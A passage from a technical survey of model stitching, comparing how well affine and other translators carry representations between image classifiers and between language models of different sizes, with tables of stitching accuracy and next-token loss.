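But the transfer was far from complete. On a logarithmic scale, the rotated vectors had 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors, and 20% in the other direction. An unconstrained linear map did only slightly better, at 27% and 23%. Two thirds of the rise went to closely related classes, so much of what transferred was information about the general kind of object. Murphy and Brostow reached 26% and 44% when they used ordinary activations from the classifiers, so the earlier figures aren't upper limits.

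### Absent, nonlinear or arranged differently

"The models hold different content" can mean that the receiver distinguishes inputs that the sender represents identically. The sender then lacks the information that distinguishes them, and no translator can restore it. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) connect this to stitching using the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal can't add information about its source. They prove that if the receiver's later layers make the best possible use of its representation, a perfect stitch exists exactly when the sender holds all the information about the task that the receiver holds. The proof allows arbitrarily complex translators.

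Information can also be present in a form that a simple translator can't use. Suppose that the sender has two coordinates, p and q, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the receiver has one coordinate equal to their product. Linear regression from (p, q) to the product has an R² of 0, while a translator that multiplies gets every case right. The return trip is hopeless for either translator, because a product of 1 may come from (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Almudévar and Ortega measure what a particular family of predictors can extract from a representation Z about a target Y by its usable information:

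usable information = lowest loss without Z − lowest loss with Z.

Each loss is the lowest any predictor in the family can achieve. In the example, (p, q) provides linear predictors with no usable information about the product, but provides complete information to predictors that can multiply.

Finally, both models may hold the same information in linearly readable form but arrange it differently. If size varies ten times as much in one model as in the other, relative to everything else, no rotation will match them, but an affine map will. Murphy and Brostow found something similar between language models. Late in the networks, the effects of their rotated vectors correlated at 0.72 with those of the receiver's own vectors, compared with 0.78 for an unconstrained linear map. Letting the rotation also rescale axes raised the correlation to 0.77, so scale accounted for nearly all of the difference.

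A single model can also arrange the same content in different ways. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) reports that a concept may have a consistent direction within one kind of image but not across kinds, a pattern it calls fragmented linearity. A linear translator fitted on photographs could therefore fail on drawings even though the vision model represents the concept in both. The fragmentation was complete in some classifiers trained on labels and weaker in newer encoders.

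Researchers can partly tell these cases apart by trying more flexible translators on held-out inputs. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. The fit always improved when they let a rotation rescale the vectors, and again when they allowed any affine map. A poor score with a rotation is therefore weak evidence that information is missing. The test can't show that information is absent, because a translator nobody has tried might still recover it.

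Missing content also doesn't explain why translation failed for the objects that Gideoni and colleagues left out of the paired training data, because the vision model and the language model each recognised those objects separately. Two nonlinear translators did about as badly as the linear one, but they had also seen no examples of those objects. The failure fits better with the models arranging the same information differently, or with too little data to learn the right map, than with lost information.

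### Whether equal predictions guarantee a translation

A theorem about language models links a missing linear map to a difference in behaviour. The final layer of a typical model gives the next token y, after a text x, a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the representation of the text and g(y) is a vector for the token. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves, for a family of models of this form, that two models with the same predictions have representations related by an invertible linear map, provided that the vectors span the whole space. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes that condition and allows the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. The linear map then relates only the parts of f(x) that affect the predictions.

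So if no such map exists, the two models must make different predictions for some input. This supports the different-content view, but only for final layers, and only if making the same predictions means assigning exactly equal probabilities. Two separately trained models never meet that standard, and the theorem doesn't give how much their predictions differ.

Equal predictions guarantee much less about the hidden variables a model might use to explain its data. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations but use different hidden variables to explain the connection between the observations. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, only if the two observations are independent given her variable and either observation alone is enough to work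 it out. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions, because two distant parts of the gas share it and have nothing else in common.

The second requirement is needed because Bob might use the first observation as his hidden variable, in which case Alice's variable must be computable from that observation alone. The same argument applies to the second observation. Wentworth and Lorell place no restriction on the form of the function, and their result also holds approximately. For neural networks, it suggests that properties visible in many parts of an input should translate most reliably, but it gives no guarantee for a detail visible in only one place.

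### What the different-content view predicts

Gideoni and colleagues reject only a strong version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which models of different modalities fully converge. They accept that partial alignment is probably real, so the successful translations by Yin and colleagues don't refute them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes much of the conflict between studies to their different criteria for alignment. Two models can share enough information to match a photograph with its caption but not enough to reconstruct the photograph's lighting.

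If models hold different content, some breakdowns should persist as models grow. Gideoni and colleagues infer this from the data, but they tested only existing models, whose success with visual analogies rose weakly with size. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) and *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) disagree about whether newer language models are still becoming more similar to vision models, but both find that models still agree less across modalities than within one.

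If the models hold different content, better translators should also stop helping at some point. Different methods should make similar errors on the same inputs, however many matched pairs they receive, whereas vec2vec's failures varied with the random seed. The errors should fall mostly on fine distinctions, since Almudévar and Ortega prove that two representations equivalent for a detailed task are also equivalent for any coarser version of it. When they grouped the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 into twenty, the stitching scores of classifiers trained on the original classes rose almost everywhere.

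The losses should also depend on direction, as they do with the four points. Within a single network, a later layer is a function of an earlier one, so the forward translator already exists, but translating back can't recover information discarded on the way. Almudévar and Ortega found large differences between the two directions for many of their layer pairs. CKA and the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score have the same value in both directions, so they can't show such differences. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) illustrates this with a random vector of 100 components and a shorter vector containing only some of them. The full vector predicts the shorter one better than the reverse, and only a score computed separately for each direction shows the difference.

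## The view that a trained stitch is poor evidence either way

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, argue that it is a mistake to treat a successful translation as a sign that two networks have something in common. Both explanations so far rely on that inference. They stitched together networks that rely on entirely different cues, without losing accuracy. They also consider a failed stitch weak evidence, because training may have missed a good map. They say that "no meaningful conclusion can be drawn from analysing the stitch connectivity".

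### Stitching colour into shape

Smith and colleagues started from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and gave each digit its own background colour, such as red behind every 0 and green behind every 1. A network can classify these images by shape or by colour. To control which cue a network used, they trained one network on images with random colours, where only the digit predicted the label, and another on images with random digits, where only the colour did.

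They then used the colour network as the sender and the digit network as the receiver, and fitted a linear stitch by task-loss matching on the images where colour and digit agree. The digit network alone classified 97.8% of these images correctly. The hybrid did better at all five cuts, reaching 99.9% at the earliest cut. By the usual standard, the two networks are fully compatible.

The colour network could still have passed on some shape information, since training on colour doesn't force a network to discard shape. Smith and colleagues therefore removed the digits altogether. They trained a sender on plain coloured squares and stitched it to a receiver trained on ordinary grey digits. They fitted and tested the stitch only on coloured squares, with one colour for each of the ten classes. The hybrid scored 100% at every cut, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own digits.

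Finally, they did without a sender. They picked ten random points in the space of the receiver's activations, one per class, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. A stitch carried these into the digit network with no loss of accuracy. The same trick with a thousand classes worked on a 50-layer classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, though only from the third block of layers on. The table gives the accuracy (%) of this and three other stitches, cut before the block named in each column:

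| Sender → receiver | Block 1 | Block 3 | Block 5 | Final classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters → ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) → birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet → stylised images | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylised images → ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

The birdsong network learned to classify ten kinds of bird from spectrograms. The stylised network learned from ImageNet photographs repainted so that texture no longer identifies the object. This encourages it to rely on shape, whereas ordinary ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture. Smith and colleagues tested each stitch on the sender's kind of input. The baseline is normally the receiver's accuracy on its own kind of input, but for the stylised network they used its accuracy on ordinary photographs, which is higher.

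The birdsong result is weaker than it looks. The hybrid beats the baseline only at the last cut, where only one linear layer of the receiver remains. If V is that layer's weight matrix, the hybrid's outputs are V(Wa + c) plus a constant. If V's ten rows are linearly independent, the right W and c can produce any linear classifier of the sender's activations. The birdsong network then contributes nothing, and 88.4% is the score of a linear classifier trained on an ImageNet model's activations. The random-cluster result is harder to dismiss, because stitching succeeded there with whole blocks of the receiver still to run.

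In the last row, whether the stylised network passes as a sender depends on the baseline. It fails against the 76.1% that the ImageNet classifier reaches on ordinary photographs, but the stitch passes at every cut against the 7.2% that the same classifier reaches on stylised images.

### Why separable clusters are enough

Suppose that red, green and blue images form tight clusters in a sender's two-dimensional space, around (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose also that the receiver's later layers return "0" for activations near (5, 5), "1" near (−5, 5) and "2" near (0, −5). The affine map

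T(a₁, a₂) = (5a₁ − 5a₂, 10a₁ + 10a₂ − 5)

sends the three colours to the three digits. An image 0.1 away from the centre of its colour lands at most about 1.4 from the centre of the digit, and the digits are at least 10 apart. An equally exact map exists for every other pairing of colours with digits. In d dimensions an affine map can do this for up to d + 1 clusters, unless their centres happen to line up, so a layer with hundreds of neurons has plenty of room for ten classes. The sender's clusters only have to be separable, and it doesn't matter what separates them.

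Smith and colleagues demonstrated this by cutting a digit classifier in two, stitching it back together, and training the stitch on labels shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. At later cuts the hybrid was as accurate as the original, although the receiver's layers now treated every 7 as an 8. They also spread their random clusters out more, which lowered the accuracy of one digit classifier from 99.7% to 96.0%. The drop fits the explanation but is small, presumably because clusters in so many dimensions hardly overlap even with a lot of noise.

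These results are consistent with Almudévar and Ortega's theorem that a perfect stitch shows the sender holds all the receiver's information about the task. On the coloured digits, colour and shape each determine the label completely, so each network holds all the other's information about the label. Their content can still differ. In Almudévar and Ortega's comparisons, stitches often kept more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy even where one layer's activations predicted the other's poorly.

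The clustering explanation also weakens Bansal and colleagues' control, in which stitches from an untrained sender did badly. Smith and colleagues stitched an untrained network into a digit classifier and tested the result on coloured squares. It scored 100% at every cut, because random weights leave plain colours easy to tell apart. The control is informative only if the task is too hard for an untrained network to separate the classes.

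### Activations that the receiver never produces

Smith and colleagues fitted their classifier stitches by task-loss matching, and Balogh and Jelasity found that this recipe fails even simpler tests. They trained ten ResNets (a common design of image classifier) and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and scored pairs of layers by the relative accuracy of a stitch. Within one network, the layer most similar to a given layer ought to be that layer itself. Between two networks that differ only in their random seed, it ought to be the layer at the same depth. The table shows how often each score picked the right layer:

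| Score | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Counterpart, ResNet | Counterpart, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Balogh and Jelasity started every stitch from the direct-matching solution, which leaves the activations unchanged when a layer is stitched to itself. Training on the task moved the stitch away from that perfect match. However, task-loss matching gave high scores to many pairs of layers, including very distant ones, as *Model Stitching* had already reported. This makes the test harsh, because when most scores are near the top, tiny differences decide which pair comes first.

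To see how distant layers could work together, they trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the activations that CIFAR-10 images normally produce there from those of unrelated images. They then measured how well the detector separated stitched activations from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. With task-loss matching, the value was often close to 1, even though most of the hybrids classified well. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. With direct matching, hybrids classified well only when their activations looked normal.

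Direct matching therefore avoids the strange activations. But in transformers it found the right counterpart layer barely more often than chance, so it isn't a reliable guide to which layers correspond.

### Failures between networks that agree

Training can also fail to find a good stitch where one certainly exists. When a network is stitched to itself at the same cut, leaving the activations unchanged would work perfectly. Smith and colleagues tried this with a colour network and a heavy penalty on the size of the stitch's weights, and accuracy at one cut fell to 23%. With the same cut and penalty, the colour network stitched into a digit network scored 66%. If these scores measured similarity, the colour network would be more like the digit network than like itself. With a penalty a tenth as large, both stitches scored 100% at that cut.

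Direct matching has a more systematic weakness. Suppose the receiver's activations have two independent coordinates: background brightness, with a variance of 100, and a cue to the class, with a variance of 1. The receiver's later layers use only the cue. The sender has both, but the translator's matrix has rank 1, so it can pass on only one direction. Direct matching passes on the brightness and reaches an R² of 100/101, or about 0.99, but the hybrid can only guess the class. Task-loss matching passes on the cue, and the hybrid classifies every image correctly with an R² of about 0.01.

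A full affine map avoids this dilemma because least squares fits each output coordinate separately. Translators with less freedom, such as rotations and maps with limited rank or penalized weights, have to give up accuracy in some directions to gain it in others. One remedy is to weight the errors. Csiszárik and colleagues tried weights based on the size of the activations, but later layers don't necessarily use the large activations.

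Even a very accurate fit leaves some error, which can grow as it passes through the receiver. If each layer increased the error by 20%, 22 more layers would multiply it by 55. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such growth when stitching two large vision models of 24 layers each, DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, which was trained on images with text. Direct matching left errors of around 0.001 at the cut but much larger ones in the receiver's final activations, especially when the cut came early.

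Task-loss matching did even worse at early cuts. After layer 2 of DINOv2, a stitch trained this way classified 25.1% of a set of satellite images correctly, compared with 49.4% for direct matching followed by a linear classifier. Mai and colleagues suggest that a randomly initialised stitch gets too little guidance from a training signal that has to pass back through 22 frozen layers. The same kind of stitch reached 51.7% when they first trained it to reproduce the receiver's final activations and then trained it on the task.

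The networks and images were the same throughout, so the 25.1% was a failure of training. Balogh and Jelasity had accepted that task-loss matching, though too lenient to prove that two networks are similar, could still provide evidence that they are not. The DINOv2 result shows that this evidence is unreliable unless someone checks that the training found a good solution.

### Matching the layers after the cut

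Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, try to avoid both faults by matching the receiver's activations at the cut and also at the layers that follow it. Let bₗ(x) be the receiver's own activations at layer l, and sₗ(x) those of the hybrid. Functional Latent Alignment, or FuLA, chooses the translator that minimises

the average over x of Σₗ Cₗ ‖sₗ(x) − bₗ(x)‖ / ‖bₗ(x)‖.

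The sum runs from the cut to the last layer before the output, and the weights Cₗ are equal by default and add up to 1. Dividing by the size of bₗ(x) puts all layers on the same scale. The first term is direct matching. The later terms penalise an error at the cut according to how much it changes the activations in the receiver's later layers. In the example with brightness and the class cue, a wrong brightness would add nothing to the later terms, while a missing cue would add to all of them, so with enough layers FuLA would pass on the cue. FuLA uses no labels, so it does not directly reward the translator for finding another route to the right answer.

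Athanasiadis and colleagues compared FuLA with task-loss matching and direct matching. They fitted direct matching on the full training set because they suspected that the usual 100 images put it at an unfair disadvantage. Their most telling test uses adversarial images, photographs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. An ordinary ResNet got 94% of normal CIFAR-10 images right and none of the adversarial ones. Networks trained to resist such changes got about 41% of the adversarial images right. When they stitched two ordinary networks together and fitted the stitch on adversarial images, task-loss matching produced a hybrid with some resistance, even though neither network had any, but the hybrid became less accurate on normal images. With FuLA and direct matching, hybrids resisted adversarial images only if at least one of the two networks did.

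In another test, they fitted the stitches on images with small added markers that revealed the class. Stitches fitted by task-loss matching came to depend on the markers and did worse on clean images, while those fitted by FuLA or direct matching kept most of their accuracy. But FuLA and direct matching also relied on the markers' positions when deep layers of a network trained on ImageNet fed a CIFAR-10 network, where there was little genuine similarity to find.

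FuLA usually produced more accurate hybrids than direct matching. The main exception was an ordinary network stitched into a resistant one and tested on adversarial images, where direct matching scored higher at deep cuts. Athanasiadis and colleagues interpret FuLA's lower score as a sign that it detects a real difference earlier. They may be right, but there is no independent measure of similarity to check this against, and they acknowledge that they can't draw definitive conclusions without one. They also tested only image classifiers.

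FuLA's results on distant layers count against part of Balogh and Jelasity's diagnosis. Although FuLA never used labels, it also gave high scores to deep layers stitched into much earlier ones and low scores in the opposite direction. Some of the apparent similarity between distant layers therefore seems to be real.

### How far careful methods help

Most of the false successes came from stitches that were trained on labels and tested on the kind of data used to fit them. Such successes are harder to obtain when a stitch is trained another way or tested on a different kind of data. Direct matching on coloured squares would reproduce the activations that a red square normally causes in a digit network, and those have no particular connection with the digit 0. Direct matching is impossible for the random clusters, because there is no image to feed to the receiver.

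Holding out images is a weak safeguard, because new coloured squares fall into the same clusters as the old ones and the stitch classifies them just as well. A useful test needs inputs on which the two cues disagree, such as a 1 on a red background, which a stitch that depends on colour would classify as a 0. Testing both directions doesn't expose the problem either. Almudévar and Ortega recommend taking the lower of the two scores, but Smith and colleagues got 99.9% from colour to digit and 100% from digit to colour at the earliest cut.

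Looking at the receiver's activations helps. Balogh and Jelasity's detectors do this, and Smith and colleagues themselves estimated how many independent directions the activations occupied in the receiver's first layer after the stitch. The estimate differed between random clusters and real images, even when accuracy was perfect. Direct matching also did well in a test where Balogh and Jelasity removed more and more directions from a layer's activations and checked whether the similarity score fell in step with the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on that layer. Across three datasets and two designs, the average rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.92 for direct matching, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA.

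Mai and colleagues added a control for what the stitch learns by itself. On the satellite images, linear classifiers trained on DINOv2 and SigLIP2 separately scored 46.7% and 53.5%, and the best stitch between the two models scored 72.2%. A stitch of the same kind inserted at the same depth into one model alone scored 69.9% for DINOv2 and 68.9% for SigLIP2, so only about two points of the gain can come from combining the models. They also fitted stitches without labels on 1.1 million general images instead of the satellite images, and accuracy on the satellite images fell by less than one point. The stitch's accuracy therefore cannot come merely from having learned the satellite task.

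The sceptical view applies most strongly to a single accuracy figure from a stitch trained on labels, and much less to a translator that is fitted without labels, works on new kinds of input, and produces normal activations in the receiving network.

### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations for the conditions that make translation harder:

| Condition | The translator is at fault | The models hold different content | A stitch is poor evidence |
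|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal size | Better fitting closes most of the gap | Large to small works better than small to large, however good the fit | A small sender looks adequate on an easy task |
| Mismatched layers | A more flexible map connects distant layers | Early to late works; late to early loses detail | The verdict changes with the loss |
| Different training data | More matched examples repair the loss | Errors concentrate on what one dataset lacked | Unrelated networks stitch well if both separate the test classes |
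| Vision and language | Better searches and more pairs keep helping | Details missing from captions stay lost | Broad categories match without any shared detail |
| Rare concepts | Adding examples of the concept is enough | Failure persists if one model never learned the concept | Average scores hide the failure |

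## Differences in model size, and why the two directions differ

A larger network usually has wider layers and performs better than a smaller one. Either difference can make translation harder in one direction than the other. Vectors from a narrow sender may be unable to fill a wide receiver's space, and a weak sender may lack information that a strong receiver normally has. Language models are convenient for separating these effects because developers often train one design in several sizes on the same text.

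### Stitching small language models to large ones

In a transformer, every token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that each layer reads and adds to. Its width is the same at every layer. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between the residual streams of a small and a large model from each of three families. The families were Pythia, a suite built for research (70 and 160 million parameters), OpenAI's GPT-2 (small and medium), and Google's Gemma-2 (2 and 9 billion).

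They picked a layer of the small model and looked for the most similar layer of the large one. They measured similarity with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which reduces each layer's activations to their main directions of variation. It then finds pairs of directions, one from each model, along which the activations correlate most strongly, and averages those correlations. They used layers near the middle of Pythia and GPT-2, and about three quarters of the way through Gemma.

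Let a be the small model's activation on a token and b the large model's. Chen and colleagues trained an upward map T↑ and a downward map T↓ together, to minimise

‖T↑(a) − b‖² + ‖T↓(b) − a‖² + α ( ‖T↓(T↑(a)) − a‖² + ‖T↑(T↓(b)) − b‖² ),

where each squared error is an average over the vector's coordinates. The first two terms are direct matching. The terms in brackets penalise the maps for failing to undo each other. Chen and colleagues set the weight α to 1 after trying several values, and found that the penalty made the stitches more faithful. They trained on 180,000 samples of web text and tested on another 1,000.

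The table gives the average next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The last two columns show round trips, in which an activation goes through both maps and returns to its own model.

| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small → large | Large → small | Small → large → small | Large → small → large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
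| Pythia | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

The upward stitches raise the loss above the receiver's own by 27% for Pythia, 11% for GPT-2 and 39% for Gemma. The downward stitches raise it by 17%, 9.1% and 8.3%. Gemma's upward stitch, the worst of these, adds 0.92 to the loss, which lowers the probability of the correct token by a factor of about 2.5 on average.

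### How much of the cost comes from the weaker model

These percentages suggest that translating from large to small is always easier. But they measure the upward stitch against the strong model and the downward stitch against the weak one. Part of the upward cost is simply the difference in quality between the two models, since half of the hybrid comes from the weaker one. Subtracting the small model's own loss separates the two parts:

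upward cost = (small alone − large alone) + (hybrid − small alone)

| Pair | Upward cost | Due to the weaker sender | Left over | Downward cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.21 |

The GPT-2 hybrid predicts text almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small alone, so its 11% shortfall reflects the limits of the sender. The Gemma hybrid is far worse than either of the models it combines, so most of its 39% shortfall comes from the translation. The Pythia hybrid falls in between. Chen and colleagues conclude that the worse model is consistently the bottleneck, which fits the GPT-2 result but not the Gemma one.

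The small model's loss is a benchmark but not a strict lower limit, because the large model's later layers might make better use of the small model's early layers than the small model's own later layers do. In that case, comparing with the GPT-2 figure understates the translation error.

The last two columns both compare against the small model by itself. By that measure, the downward direction is harder for Pythia and GPT-2 and easier for Gemma. The sender is the stronger model in the downward direction, so a weak sender can't explain the drop in performance. Three pairs are too few to say what makes Gemma different. It has the largest models, but Chen and colleagues also cut it at a later depth and fitted its maps on shorter passages.

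### The rank limit

Width imposes a limit of its own. Let T(a) = Wa + c be an affine map from d dimensions to a larger number, D. The matrix W has d columns, w₁ to w_d, and

Wa = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_d w_d.

Every output is a weighted sum of the same d columns, shifted by c, so all outputs lie in a flat slice with at most d dimensions. The residual stream has 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2 9B, so the outputs of a translation from 2B to 9B are constant along at least 1,280 independent directions of the larger space.

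The resulting error depends on how much the receiver's activations vary in the missing directions. Suppose the receiver has three uncorrelated coordinates with variances 6, 3 and 1, and the sender has two dimensions. The best slice contains the first two coordinates, so R² can't exceed 0.9. In general, the error is at least the sum of the D − d smallest variances along the cloud's principal directions. The effect on the receiver's output may be larger or smaller than this error suggests, depending on whether its later layers use the missing directions. A smooth nonlinear translator could bend the slice to follow the cloud more closely, but its outputs would still form a surface of at most d dimensions.

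The same limit explains why the two round trips differ. Take the simplest case, one dimension and two:

- T↑ sends a to (a, 2a).
- T↓ sends (b₁, b₂) to 0.2b₁ + 0.4b₂.

Going up and then down gives 0.2a + 0.8a = a, so nothing is lost. Going down and then up leaves points on the line through the origin and (1, 2) unchanged, but sends points perpendicular to that line, such as (2, −1), to (0, 0). With more dimensions, the downward map can exactly undo the upward one as long as the columns of W are linearly independent, but the upward map can never fully undo the downward one.

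Chen and colleagues found that mapping from the small model to the large one and back loses less than 1% for every pair, while mapping from large to small and back loses 1.4% for GPT-2, 4.7% for Pythia and 13% for Gemma. The near-perfect small-to-large results are weak evidence that the models are similar, because almost any map from a small model to a larger one, even a random map, can be undone by a second map, and Chen and colleagues trained their maps to undo each other.

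The round trip in the other direction is more informative because it bounds the damage done by the rank limit. Both it and the upward stitch end with T↑, so their outputs lie in the same 2,304-dimensional slice of Gemma-2 9B's space. Some points in that slice let the large model reach a loss of 2.66, so the slice can account for at most 0.30 of the 0.92 that the upward stitch adds to the loss. The other 0.62 arises because the small model's activations land at different points in the slice from the large model's own.

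Either the small model lacks the information needed to pick the right points, or it has the information and the upward map misplaces it. The round trip can't show which, because the training penalty pushed T↓ to fit as much of b as possible into the small space, including into directions in which the small model's own activations barely vary. So 2,304 numbers can hold most of what Gemma-2 9B uses at that layer, but Gemma-2 2B may not compute those numbers. The upward map might also do better with task-loss matching, which Chen and colleagues avoided because of how much compute it takes.

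### Moving a sparse autoencoder

The maps can also carry tools built for one model over to another. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. If x is the activation (as a row of numbers), the autoencoder computes

f = σ(xW_e + b_e), then fW_d + b_d,

where σ sets most entries of f to zero, and each row of W_d is the direction of one feature. Chen and colleagues applied a small model's autoencoder to the large model by mapping the large model's activation down, running the autoencoder, and mapping the result up. Both maps are affine, so they can be folded into the weights. If P↓ and P↑ are the matrices of the two maps, the new autoencoder has encoder P↓W_e and decoder W_dP↑, with adjusted constants, and it works directly on the large model's activations.

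The table compares the original autoencoder on the small model with the transferred one on the large model. Unexplained variance is 1 − R², and added loss is the rise in next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

| Pair | Unexplained variance, original | Unexplained variance, transferred | Added loss, original | Added loss, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
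| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Chen and colleagues offer the rank limit as a partial explanation, since all the transferred features lie in the same subspace. But the rank limit also applies to the round trip without the autoencoder, where the penalty for GPT-2 is only 0.04. The original autoencoder's penalty for GPT-2 small is 0.08. If these penalties simply added up, the transferred autoencoder's penalty would be about 0.12, an eighth of the actual figure. Pythia shows a similar excess, while for Gemma the two penalties add up to 0.80, close to the observed 0.85.

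A plausible reason for the excess is that the downward map stores part of the large model's activation in directions the small model hardly uses. The round trip can recover that part, but an autoencoder trained only on the small model's activations would discard it. Nobody has tested this. If it's right, the small model's own features can describe less of the large model's activation than a good round trip suggests.

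The transferred features were still a useful starting point. When Chen and colleagues continued training the Pythia autoencoder on the larger model, it reached high levels of explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one started from random weights, including the computation used to fit the maps. Its features also rotated less during training than randomly initialised ones, so many of them were already close to directions that suit the larger model.

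Probes transferred better still. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property of the text from a model's activations. Chen and colleagues trained probes on the smaller Pythia model and applied them to the larger model's activations after mapping those into the smaller model's activation space. On average over eight datasets, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. Probes that used only a few transferred autoencoder features did poorly on computer code and on identifying languages. Retraining them on the same features restored their accuracy, so the features still carried the relevant information and only the probes' weights needed to change.

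### Plugging a stronger representation into a weaker network

In the experiments with language models, a stronger sender never improved a weaker receiver. Bansal and colleagues had found the opposite with image classifiers in 2021. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at 0.25, 1 and 2 times the standard width. When they replaced a narrower network's early layers with a wider network's, the narrower network became more accurate. Putting the narrower network's layers into the wider one brought no such gain.

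The advantages of more training data and longer training also carried over, as the advantage of wider layers did. A network trained on 10,000 images improved when it received the early layers of one trained on 25,000, and a network trained for 80 passes through the data improved with layers from one trained for 160. CKA between the narrowest and widest networks was between 0.7 and 0.9, but CKA doesn't measure which network is better.

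These results probably differ from those of Chen and colleagues largely because the two groups fitted their stitches differently. Chen and colleagues used direct matching, in which a perfect fit gives exactly the receiver's own loss, and anything extra that gets through from the sender's activations counts as error. Bansal and colleagues used task-loss matching, so their translator could pass on anything extra that improved the receiver's answers.

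Bansal and colleagues argue that better networks learn better versions of the same features, because otherwise the weaker network couldn't have used them. They point out that a network trained on few images might have relied on simple cues such as a patch of sky, and one trained on many on complex cues that the weaker network couldn't decode. But Smith and colleagues' stitches from colour networks to digit networks show that a receiver can use features it has never learned, as long as the sender separates the classes. A stronger sender separates the classes better, so it could improve the receiver even if the two networks shared few features. The gains from extra training data fit this reading. Stitches at the first few layers performed about equally well whatever the sender had been trained on, and the differences appeared in the middle layers, where classes have begun to separate.

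### Steering a large model with a small one

A translator that fails on whole activations may still succeed on single directions. Experimenters usually test this by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a particular way. The vector is typically the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map connects any two models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), whatever their sizes. They imagine a universal space of features that is wider than either model. An input x has a vector u in that space, and each model keeps a compressed version of it. Leaving out constants, the small model has P_S u and the large one P_L u, where both matrices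 have fewer rows than columns. The translation from small to large is then

A = P_L P_S⁺,

where P_S⁺, the pseudoinverse of P_S, takes the small model's vector back to the universal space.

Bello and colleagues treat this translation as exact when both models respond to the same features with the same strength, but the large model must also discard everything that the small model discards. This is because the pseudoinverse restores only the part of u that the small model kept and sets the rest to zero. Suppose that u records topic, grammar and tone, and that the large model keeps all three while the small model keeps only topic and grammar. Translating down is exact because it just drops the tone, but translating up leaves the tone blank, much like the missing coordinate in the four-point example of Gideoni and colleagues. If small models keep a subset of what large ones keep, this framework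 predicts that directions that the small model represents will transfer upward even though whole activations won't.

Bello and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2 2B and 9B, the pair for which the full upward stitch did worst. They fitted the map on ten million tokens of text and used it to carry steering vectors from the smaller model to the larger one. They measured how strongly the larger model preferred one answer to the other on a set of multiple-choice tasks. Its preferences under transferred vectors closely tracked its preferences under vectors computed in the larger model itself. Transfer also worked in both directions for a vector that changes how chat models respond to requests.

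The close tracking on the multiple-choice tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sets of preferences come from the same large model answering the same questions. If steering changed the answers only a little, even a useless vector would leave the two sets highly correlated.

Bello and colleagues' more direct evidence for a linear relation is also weak. They used linear regression to predict the 16,384 feature directions of an autoencoder for Gemma-2 2B from those of an autoencoder for Gemma-2 9B. The total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) was about 114, far below the error for random matrices. If every feature direction has length 1, as is usual for such autoencoders, the squared lengths add up to 16,384 and the squared errors to about 13,000, so the regression explains roughly 21% of the total. A regression with 3,584 inputs and 16,384 examples would explain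 about 22% of pure noise. The random matrices presumably had a larger error because their rows were much longer. There was also little reason to expect a match, because the features of two separately trained autoencoders are in unrelated orders.

### From 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

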